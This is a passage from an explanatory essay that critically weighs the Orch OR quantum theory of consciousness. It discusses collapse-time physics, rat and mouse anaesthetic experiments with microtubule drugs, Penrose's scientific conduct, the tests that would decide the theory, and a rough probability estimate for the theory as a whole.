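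Since 2014 the theory has allowed much faster collapses, for example after 10⁻⁷ seconds, as Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review. Quantum states would then need to last only that long. But by Penrose's formula, a shorter lifetime requires a larger *E*, and so more protein in the superposition. A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, while one after 10⁻⁷ seconds requires about 10¹⁵. The superposition therefore needs protection for less time, but its larger size usually makes it harder to protect.

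Faster collapses also no longer match the pace of thought. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that slow rhythms arise as beats, like the throbbing of two piano strings that are slightly out of tune. Oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would beat 40 times a second. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the brain produces such beats.

Even the slower version needs a single quantum state spread over about 20,000 neurons, and the laboratory evidence is on a far smaller scale. Researchers have measured how far energy from light travels between parts of the tubulin in isolated microtubules, and *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, about a quarter of the width of one tube. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened it to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Other experiments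 found that large groups of microtubules can emit ultraviolet light cooperatively, a quantum effect that works at room temperature. These discoveries are real, but they concern electrons that absorb and emit light, whereas Penrose's formula requires a mass that is in two places at once.

In a calculation McQueen discusses, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and others worked out how many neurons Orch OR would need if it used Diósi's equation with an *R*₀ large enough to satisfy the radiation limits from the underground experiments. For a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, they found it would need 4 × 10¹⁷, several million times as many as a brain contains. Penrose and Hameroff never proposed this version, but its failure leaves them more dependent on Penrose's unfinished account of collapse.

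A quantum state in microtubules would also not explain why its collapse should feel like anything. Penrose's theory links experience to that collapse, but the Google scientist Hartmut Neven has proposed that experience arises when a superposition forms, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) adds that Orch OR gives no explicit account of how people deliberate. Ma and Wang consider Orch OR the most developed quantum theory of experience, but conclude that neither it nor its rivals yet meet the standards they set.

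### Rats, mice and anaesthetics

Supporters of Orch OR find their best evidence in anaesthesia. If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make them work more slowly. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They timed how long each rat breathed 4% isoflurane before it could no longer turn over when laid on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a stabiliser that reaches the brain, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

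But every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so rats that simply got used to isoflurane would produce the same pattern. Four rats that never received the drug did get used to isoflurane, and after about 70 days they too took 69 seconds longer. The drug sessions covered a shorter period, and Khan and colleagues estimate that habituation added no more than about 40 seconds in that time, which they consider too little to explain the result. But their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 37 to 109 seconds, which includes 40. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. They could have removed most of the doubt by injecting a second group of rats with only the solvent over the same weeks.

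Na Li and colleagues did use separate groups in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025). They randomly assigned mice to a drug or to salt water, and slowly raised the amount of isoflurane in the air.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane needed with the drug | With salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
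| Vinblastine | Breaks down | 0.74% | 0.98% |

The percentages are the concentrations at which half the mice could no longer turn over. Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat experiment, made the mice easier to anaesthetise, which is the opposite of what Orch OR predicts. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, had almost the same effect. Paclitaxel shifted the result slightly in the predicted direction, but little of it reaches the brain.

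Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, nevertheless write that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. Wiest's laboratory ran the rat experiment. Ma and Wang also call the mouse study a broad replication. The mouse study does support an interaction, but it gives the theory little support because the drug increased sensitivity and the theory predicts resistance. It doesn't refute the rat result either, since the drugs, doses and species differed.

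A clear effect in the predicted direction would still not settle whether the quantum part of the theory is right. Microtubules carry supplies to the junctions between neurons, so a drug that alters them could change how the brain responds to an anaesthetic by ordinary chemistry. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may fit their results. Isoflurane also acts on other proteins. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) describes mice with a single change in a protein that releases calcium inside cells. The change stopped isoflurane from activating the protein and made the mice more resistant to the gas.

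Defenders reply that no one has found a single ordinary target that explains all anaesthetics, even though a drug's strength closely follows how well it dissolves in oil. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) cites this as a reason to look at greasy pockets inside tubulin, but many other proteins have such pockets. There may also be no single target. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026), a review of the cellular evidence, links anaesthesia to several kinds of cell and process.

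### Penrose's record and conduct

Penrose has made few checkable claims far from his own subjects, but one closer to them is informative. In 2010 he and Vahe Gurzadyan reported rings in the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and took them as traces of a universe that existed before it. Other groups soon found such rings about as often in simulated skies that assumed no earlier universe. Penrose went on to look for other traces. This is a reason for some caution when he sees support for a favourite theory in noisy data, though one case is weak evidence of his overall accuracy.

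Penrose has handled his claim about collapse well. In 2003 he and three colleagues proposed an experiment that could refute his formula. He also answered critics of his Gödel argument in print, with reasoning they could check. They found fault with it, but he hasn't given up the argument. In a 2024 conversation, he was still explaining why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics. FQxI, an institute that funds research on the foundations of physics, posted the conversation in November 2026.

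"Crank" is therefore the wrong word for Penrose, because cranks ignore specific refutations for years. He may well be wrong about Gödel's theorem, and stubborn about it, but he has engaged with the objections. He also shouldn't be blamed for how other supporters describe the mouse study. The theory's defenders do deserve scrutiny when they suggest replacing parts of it. Wiest and Puniani, for example, write that if future experiments exclude Penrose's account of collapse, other collapse theories could take its place. That is possible, but each replacement would be a new theory and would need its own evidence.

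### Which tests would decide?

The clearest test of Penrose's theory is of its physics. A 2003 proposal was to put a mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. Donadi and colleagues calculate that Penrose's formula predicts a lifetime of 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. If collapses happen at random, like radioactive decays, only exp(−5), or 0.7%, of superpositions should last five times the predicted lifetime. So if most of them lasted that long, the formula would be wrong. If they disappeared at the predicted rate, experimenters would still have to show that the lifetime depends on mass as Penrose says and not on heat or stray gas.

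Nobody can do this yet. When Donadi and colleagues wrote, the heaviest molecules that physicists had put into a clear superposition had a mass of about 10⁻²³ kilograms, a hundred billion times less than the mirror's. Vibrating crystals had come closer to the mirror's mass, but their states lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

A larger drug trial with random assignment could establish whether microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but it couldn't show that quantum states matter. To show that, researchers would need to detect a quantum signal from microtubules in a living brain and find that different anaesthetics weaken it in proportion to their strength. Ma and Wang recommend publishing the plan for such experiments in advance. Experiments can't fix Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which needs a better proof.

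### How probable is the whole theory?

The figures below are rough judgements, and someone who knows the subjects better might reasonably change any of them several times over.

| Claim | Probability on its own | Probability if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding is not computable | 2% | 2% |
| Gravity collapses quantum states roughly as Penrose says | 5% | 25% |
| Collapses in microtubules produce consciousness | 0.5% | 20% |

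The first claim gets a probability of 2% because its main argument fails and no known physics supports it. The second is more probable because it comes from an expert on gravity, addresses a real gap in quantum theory and has not failed a direct test. It gets no more than 5% because most physicists see no need for such a process and its most natural detailed version has failed. The third is the least probable because it requires the states to survive, extend across thousands of neurons, affect how those neurons fire and somehow amount to experience.

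For the whole theory, all three claims must be true together:

P(all three) = 2% × 25% × 20% = 0.1%.

That is a fifth of the probability of the least probable claim. The whole theory can never be more probable than any of its parts, because it is true only if every part is true. Here it is less probable than even the least probable part, because microtubules could produce consciousness even if Penrose were wrong about gravity or computers.

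Multiplying the figures in the middle column would give 1 in 200,000, which is too low because each claim, if true, makes the others more likely. If human understanding were beyond computation, the brain would have to rely on some unknown physics, and Penrose's is one of the few definite proposals. But 0.1% is slightly too high, since the theory also requires the outcomes of collapses to be non-computable.

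A clear failure of the mirror experiment would rule out Penrose's version of the theory. On these figures, a success would raise the probability of the claim about gravity from 5% to nearly 100%, and that of the whole theory from 0.1% to about 2% (0.1 ÷ 5). Penrose would then have made a major discovery in physics, but his theory of consciousness would still probably be wrong.
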